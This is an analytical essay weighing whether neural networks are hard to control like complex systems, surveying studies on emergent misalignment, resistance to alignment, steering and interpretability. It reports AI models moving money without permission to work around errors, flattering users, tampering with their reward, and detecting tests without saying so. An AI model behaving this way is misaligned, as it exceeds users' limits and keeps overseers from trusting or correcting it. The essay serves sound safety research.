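The LessWrong commenter made two further objections that apply to all of Steinhardt's examples. One is that the thesis is partly circular, because people call a system complex when they find it hard to understand, and a system that nobody understands is hard to control. Steinhardt's definition of a complex adaptive system avoids this problem, but his 2023 definition of emergence, as behaviour that does not easily reduce to smaller scales, does not fully avoid it. The problem is an old one in the field, since Herbert Simon's 1962 definition, quoted in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025), counts a system as complex if inferring the whole from its parts is not trivial. But a system whose behaviour is hard to infer is not necessarily hard to control, so the link between the two still needs evidence.

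The other objection is that the examples mostly describe one attempt at control and stop when it fails. Feedback can make an attempt fail, but it also gives the controller information for the next one. A city that builds a highway and sees it fill up can try a toll. Steinhardt himself draws a lesson from failure when he says doctors should give enough antibiotics to kill all the bacteria by a wide margin, because low doses let some survive and evolve resistance.

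Kolt and colleagues argue that learning from failure may not be enough when harm spreads quickly, because the information may arrive too late to act on. For example, border closures do most to stop a pandemic early on, when officials know least about the disease. The value of repeated attempts therefore depends on how fast the damage grows and whether people can survive the early mistakes.

In *How to tame a complex system*, on the blog The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford doesn't discuss Steinhardt but argues more broadly that people's inability to fully predict or control complex systems doesn't matter much. Nobody controls the weather, but irrigation and sturdy buildings protect people from most of it. Pathogens evolve, yet sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics have reduced deaths from infectious disease by orders of magnitude, because the system has some simple features. Almost all germs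 travel by a few routes, such as food, water, air and insect bites, and enough heat kills nearly all of them. Crawford writes that a system doesn't have to be predictable; "it just has to have known variability". Engineers cannot foresee the next flood, but they can find out how high a hundred-year flood is and build the levee higher.

Steinhardt also uses pathogens as an example, but he cites drugs that stop working, while Crawford cites the fall in mortality over about 150 years. Both are accurate, but the contrast suggests that Steinhardt's list overstates how often control fails, and ecologists or central bankers could presumably add other successes. Even evolving populations may allow some formal guarantees. *Online Control in Population Dynamics* (2024) gives a method for steering them whose results provably come close to those of the best policy in a broad class, although the proof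 covers only populations that follow a linear model.

Crawford's argument carries over to AI less easily than it first appears. The levee works because the range of floods is known and water doesn't adapt to get past it. If new abilities appear with scale, developers don't know the range of what a model might do. Much of his evidence also concerns insulation, which is poorly suited to a technology that people build to connect to their work.

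### Whether a network adapts as traffic does

This matters for neural networks only if they resemble these systems in the relevant way. During training, the weights do adapt to one another, since the best change to one depends on the values of the others. But gradient descent adjusts all of them to lower a single loss, while each driver tries to shorten one trip. If the 4,000 drivers in Braess's example all tried to minimize their total travel time, adding a road could never increase it, because they could leave the road empty. Training can still go badly when the loss is a poor measure of what the developers want, but traffic is a poor guide to that failure because it doesn't come from competing goals among the parts of the system.

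Steinhardt anticipated a similar objection. He concedes that neurons, unlike the animals, people and firms in his other examples, are not adaptive agents, but he calls this only a partial disanalogy. One of his replies is that groups of neurons might become agent-like. He compares this to obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which a compulsion to clean, for example, comes with rationalisations for giving in to it and may lead the person to resist treatment. On this view, part of the brain has acquired an aim and a means of protecting it. Steinhardt argues that if this can happen in a brain, it may also happen in an artificial network.

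This establishes only a possibility. Quintin Pope and the AI researcher Nora Belrose give a reason to doubt it in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They argue that if part of a network were secretly plotting, gradient descent would tend to dismantle it and reuse its circuitry for something that improves performance. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, answers that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. He suspects that the brain edits desires with a cruder method than gradient descent, so Pope and Belrose's point still stands for present language models. But gradient descent would not remove a circuit that does not hold back performance during training.

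Steinhardt's other reply is much better. He argues that a model is part of a larger system of users, firms and other models, where feedback and adaptation can occur even if the neurons are not agents. Some users try to get around a chatbot's safeguards, and their methods change as the safeguards do. If writing assistants make one style easier than others, that style may spread, enter the training data for the next models and become harder to replace.

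Kolt and colleagues develop this reply with examples from several kinds of AI. An algorithm that predicts house prices can influence what buyers pay, and those prices then feed its later predictions. Recommendation systems strengthen the tastes they respond to. Workers paid to label training data sometimes use another model to do it, so that model's errors can pass to the one being trained. When many products depend on one model, a flaw in it can cause many failures at once.

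Not all of these loops are harmful. Training on text from other models can degrade a model, but Kolt and colleagues note that such data was central to reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. They also think that AI in closed or weakly connected settings probably poses less severe risks, so how closely a model resembles traffic, ecosystems and economies depends partly on where people deploy it. They recommend that regulators act early and update rules as new information arrives, so they assume that some control is possible.

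### What resetting a model changes

Pope goes furthest in arguing against the analogy. He is a doctoral student in computer science who puts the chance of "pure AI doom" below 1%, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. He compares controlling AI with controlling people. Parents and governments influence only a small part of what a person experiences, and they cannot choose what the brain learns from it. Developers choose all of a model's training data and the objective used to score it. After an experiment, they can also restore the model to its exact original state, so the first trial doesn't affect the next. Psychologists and economists can't do this, because a person remembers the first trial and an economy never returns to its earlier state.

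Steinhardt made part of this argument in his 2022 appendix, where he also guessed that economists would know much more about general laws if they could experiment as freely as machine-learning researchers do. He does not return to the point in his 2023 post, although it bears directly on the analogy with financial markets.

Resetting a model does not erase what its users have learned. Pope discusses jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its developers' restrictions, and says they only show that different people control the model at different times. He compares blaming the model to watching table tennis and concluding that the ball has an intrinsic tendency to reverse direction. His argument works for the network alone, but not for the larger system that includes users and developers. A developer who wants the model to refuse certain requests is one of the players and faces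 opponents who adapt, which is the difficulty Steinhardt described.

Present language models do not change their weights as they think, but Byrnes expects more powerful AI to keep learning as people do, so it would no longer be quite the system its developers had tested. Belrose replied that developers could include this learning in the experiments and observe how the AI learns in different environments. That would help, but they could test only a sample of a much larger set of possible histories. Byrnes also allows that many of the essay's optimistic claims seem plausible for AI trained roughly as it is now.

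Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that even perfect experiments would be enough. He writes in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that having a network's weights is far from understanding them, and that a capable AI could find ways to tell a test from a real opportunity to escape control. He adds that people's first theories tend to fail in new conditions. Newtonian mechanics, for example, had enormous empirical support but broke down at high energies. Physicists could revise it, but Soares thinks humanity would not survive a comparable mistake about a superintelligent AI.

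Pope answered that Soares had misread the essay. Gradient descent gives developers direct influence over a network's weights whether or not they understand those weights, much as the LessWrong commenter's planners could learn from repeated attempts without a full theory of traffic. This is a good reply to the point about understanding, but it doesn't address the point about tests, because repeating an experiment thousands of times helps little if the model behaves differently when the experiment is over.

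## What happens when people try to steer neural networks

Steinhardt has made one prediction that suggests neural networks are fairly easy to steer and another that suggests they are hard to steer. In 2022 he considered how networks behave when their training data leaves the intended behaviour unclear, and rated them about 8 on a scale from 0 (completely random) to 10 (exactly as intended). For example, a network trained only on American street scenes may misread French signs, but it will probably ignore the text or substitute a similar-looking American sign. He expected "even fairly weak signals" to push a capable network towards the right generalisation, because it would have only a few plausible ones to choose from. This assumed that the training data was reasonably diverse and that the network was accurate on it (about 97% or better on a yes-or-no task). A year later he predicted that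 networks would start to resist change, and he warned developers not to count on fine-tuning to repair a model that pretraining had left misaligned.

A neural network can be hard to control because attempts to change it fail, because the changes wear off, or because they have side effects. Resistance would cause the first two problems. Side effects are compatible with the weak-signals prediction, since a model that responds to slight pressure may also respond to pressure nobody meant to apply.

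### Changes that wear off

The best experimental support for resistance comes from Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They fine-tuned three Llama models on general instructions, truthful answers or safe conversation, and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. Then they trained earlier checkpoints on answers generated by later ones, and later checkpoints on answers generated by earlier ones. Training a later checkpoint back toward an earlier one gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons.

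The gap between the two losses ranged from almost nothing to 30%, and on the safety data it was under 6% in seven of nine cases. The losses also come from different texts, and one set of answers may be easier to predict, so this is weak evidence that changes don't take hold.

Their evidence that changes don't last is stronger. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster, and then levelled off. The initial decline was also faster in larger models (they compared 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining. Steinhardt expected resistance to arise later, so this trend supports his view, although these models are all small by current standards.

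Ji and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the datasets to springs in series, where the stiffer spring stretches less. In their theory, further training changes a model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to its size:

|Dᵢ| · ΔKLᵢ ≈ constant,

where |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i and ΔKLᵢ is the change in the distance between the model's output distribution and that dataset's. If the pretraining data is a million times larger than the fine-tuning data, new training should disturb the fine-tuning about a million times as much. The proof treats the model as if it had learned all the data at once, however, while developers fine-tune last. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

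Researchers in these experiments trained the models in the opposite direction, and a few hundred examples undid much of what thousands had taught. The models did not drift back by themselves, the way traffic grows to fill a new road. The result is a problem for anyone who releases a model's weights, because others can retrain the model. But it fits the weak-signals prediction, with the signal pointing the wrong way, nearly as well as it fits resistance to change. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats the reversion as a problem developers can reduce by choosing data carefully. According to the paper, the examples that do most to trigger it are those with large gradients, where the aligned model's predictions differ most from the new targets.

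### Narrow training with broad effects

Side effects are easier to demonstrate. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to answer some ordinary questions by saying that AI should enslave humans or by giving violent advice, an effect the researchers call emergent misalignment. On a selected set of such questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

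In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The insecure code was identical whether or not the user had requested it, so the effect probably came from what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

This result supports Steinhardt's account of how models generalise more than his optimism about it. The model's behaviour seemed to follow one of a small set of plausible generalisations, and a slight change of context switched which one. Thousands of answers with the same kind of fault are not diverse data, so the experiment falls outside his conditions, but developers often fine-tune on narrow data.

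In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested a much weaker training signal. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning, showing it no examples of bad answers and only scoring its own answers higher when they were wrong. The model became broadly misaligned here too. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data, and found mild misalignment when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure.

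Developers do not seem able to keep the narrow skill and avoid the misalignment by stopping training early, since Betley and colleagues found that the two did not develop at separate stages. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule and found no strong runs that learned the task equally well while staying better aligned.

Researchers have had more success predicting the damage. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations were from the centre of the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the centre. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was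 −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

That number somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20, which removes noise, and reported the result from the network layer that worked best. Still, it is evidence against the idea that side effects in networks can't be foreseen. When they rewrote the same content in a different format, such as medical advice as computer code, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. A developer who knew about these findings could test a dataset before training on it.

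### How easily the damage reverses

Wang and colleagues also took the GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps and about 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, worked almost as well and left 0.5% misaligned. This result is the clearest success for the weak-signals prediction, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network resists correction.

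Those figures overstate how complete the repair was. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so although it had lost the broad effect, it kept more of the original habit. Wang and colleagues warn that their result covers only this kind of misalignment, which was conspicuous and came from a brief, narrow fine-tuning. Their account may also fit with that of Ji and colleagues. If GPT-4o's good behaviour came from far more training than the 6,000 bad examples, the second fine-tuning was restoring earlier behaviour, whereas a model misaligned from the start would have no good behaviour to restore.

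Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, doubt that the quick recovery is robust. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model recovered within 40 examples and then seemed unaffected by the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, much of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. They ran most of this on one model and one dataset, with eight test questions, so it does not overturn the OpenAI result, but it is a good reason to repeat that experiment with answers of equal length.

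### Acting on a model's internal activity

Instead of retraining a model, researchers can intervene on its internal activity while it runs. Disabling components can have little effect, however, because networks are redundant and other components can compensate. On this point Steinhardt cited *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which he wrote with Kevin Wang and others. The study examined how the small language model GPT-2 finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the researchers disabled the components that supply "Mary", backup components took over, and the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), by Rushing and Nanda, found such compensation in several model families, but it was partial and noisy.

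Adding something to the activity works better than removing a part. Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are a simple example. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the method. Researchers start from a plain description of a trait, such as flattery, and record the model's activity when prompts bring the trait out and when they discourage it. The vector v is the difference between the two averages. While the model is running, they replace its activity h with

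h + αv,

where a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. They can also use v to monitor the trait without changing anything. Chen and colleagues found that suppressing a trait after training could reduce the model's general ability. Adding the unwanted vector during fine-tuning, so that training had less reason to build the trait into the weights, did less harm.

Wang and colleagues similarly found features inside a model that control emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activity into many features, and searched 2.1 million features for those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data. They narrowed these down to ten by testing which ones changed behaviour. The strongest, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the normal GPT-4o misaligned,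 and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It also gave early warning, becoming more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and behavioural tests still detected no misalignment.

Later work supports the idea that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features in four open-weight models, inducing misalignment rates of up to 62% and returning misaligned models almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting the relevant structure before any misaligned model existed, which makes that structure a more plausible cause of the misalignment.

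This evidence counts against Steinhardt's claim that self-organised systems offer no obvious point of intervention, because researchers found a way to steer a trait that nobody designed. But an intervention that works on one model can fail on another. Li and colleagues compared the directions associated with misalignment in versions of the same model trained on different data. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), while the similarity between those for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model increased its misalignment. An engineer who assumed there was one general "evil" direction would have made the model worse while trying to fix it, which is the kind of backfire Steinhardt described.

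A successful intervention can also be shallower than it looks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that adjusting individual neurons steers open-weight models about as well as trained methods do, which suggests control may need simpler tools than researchers had thought. But they also examined "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a developer who checked only the model's answers would think the model had forgotten it.

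Steinhardt predicted in 2022 that developers would need better interpretability tools to tell a model that does what people want from one that fools them, and he thought such tools were within reach. Much of his work since then has been building them at Transluce, a research laboratory. Its Monitor interface (2024) lets a user see which concepts are active in a model and turn them down. In one demonstration, a Llama model incorrectly ranked 9.11 above 9.8, and the active concepts included Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. Turning down the neurons linked to Bible verses helped the model answer correctly. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), he and his colleagues trained a second network to answer questions about a model's behaviour from its internal activity.

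Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes detected that it was being tested without saying so. This partly addresses Soares's worry that a model might behave differently in tests, because auditors can at least look for signs of it. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says Anthropic's work on the same problem in an earlier model influenced his own turn towards practical methods.

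Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into parts and showing how the parts interact. By December 2026 it had shifted towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, because a complete explanation had proved difficult and translating network activity into text was proving more tractable. Such tools now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Steinhardt seems to have been right that networks are hard to take apart like machines, but the team's experience suggests that useful control does not require a complete explanation.

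### Feedback after release

All of these experiments study a model in isolation, but Steinhardt's better argument was about the feedback loops around it. He tested this with Pan, Jones and Jagadeesan in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In one experiment, a model repeatedly revised its posts to make them more engaging, using its earlier posts as a guide. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic. In another, a model that ran into errors during a task looked for ways around them. Some of these workarounds, such as moving money without permission, broke limits that the user would have expected it to respect. The weights never changed, so a test that gave the model one question at a time would have missed the problem. The first experiment measured engagement using simulated judgements rather than real readers, but the mechanism does not depend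 on that.

A larger case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began to withdraw the update three days later. The new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the new reward, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The company's standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

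The episode is mixed evidence about control. A weak signal changed the model's behavior a lot, as Steinhardt predicted in 2022, but in a direction its developers did not want. The flaw, like the wrong answers in the study by Wen and colleagues, was also one that users' approval would tend to hide. But OpenAI noticed within days and restored the earlier version, which supports Pope's point about resetting a model. A reset would have helped less if the damage had been hard to see, or if the model had already done something irreversible.

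### Steinhardt's safety proposals

In 2023 Steinhardt drew several lessons from complex systems for making AI safe. One was to start with high-quality oversight, because a model that begins with careless evaluators could learn to fool them and then gradually get better at it as they improve. Under strict oversight from the start, successful deception would require a large leap. One could test this by training two copies of a model, one under steadily improving oversight and the other under good oversight throughout, but no published study seems to have made quite this comparison. The closest is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattery. The model very rarely went on to tamper with its own reward, but a model without that training did not do so at all, which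 is consistent with Steinhardt's advice.

Researchers have tested Steinhardt's proposal to build safety in from pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters with varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced a measure of misalignment from 45% to 9%, and the difference shrank but persisted through later training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training meant to teach them this information, far more than models that had learned it and then been trained to forget it. Both results support Steinhardt's proposal and fit the theory of Ji and colleagues that whatever a model learns from the most data is hardest to dislodge. However, neither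 study used a frontier model, and leaving out knowledge is easier than instilling good aims.

He also recommended a greater diversity of models, so that some might catch or stop others that go wrong. Current models may be less diverse than their number suggests. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Models that share factual mistakes could still differ in their aims, so the proposal could still work, but buying from several suppliers is probably not enough to ensure diversity. Steinhardt also noted that models with different goals could behave worse as a group.

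The GPT-4o episode and the experiments by Pan and colleagues confirm that feedback loops can do harm. They do not test a way to prevent it, though they suggest that developers should evaluate models over many rounds of interaction. Steinhardt was most worried about loops in which AI rapidly improves its own capabilities or changes its goals, and an experiment with social media posts provides little evidence about those.

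His idea of training models to have limited aims remains largely untested. He suggested training a model to pursue each of many different goals only up to a certain point, in the hope that it would learn restraint in general. Emergent misalignment makes this more plausible than it was in 2023, since it shows that narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly. It also shows that developers may be wrong about what the model has learned. Experiments on existing models cannot settle whether to follow his remaining proposal, which is to leave some systems unbuilt. He modelled it on synthetic biology, where researchers accept that some organisms are too dangerous to make without strong justification and safeguards. He thought machine learning had no such culture.
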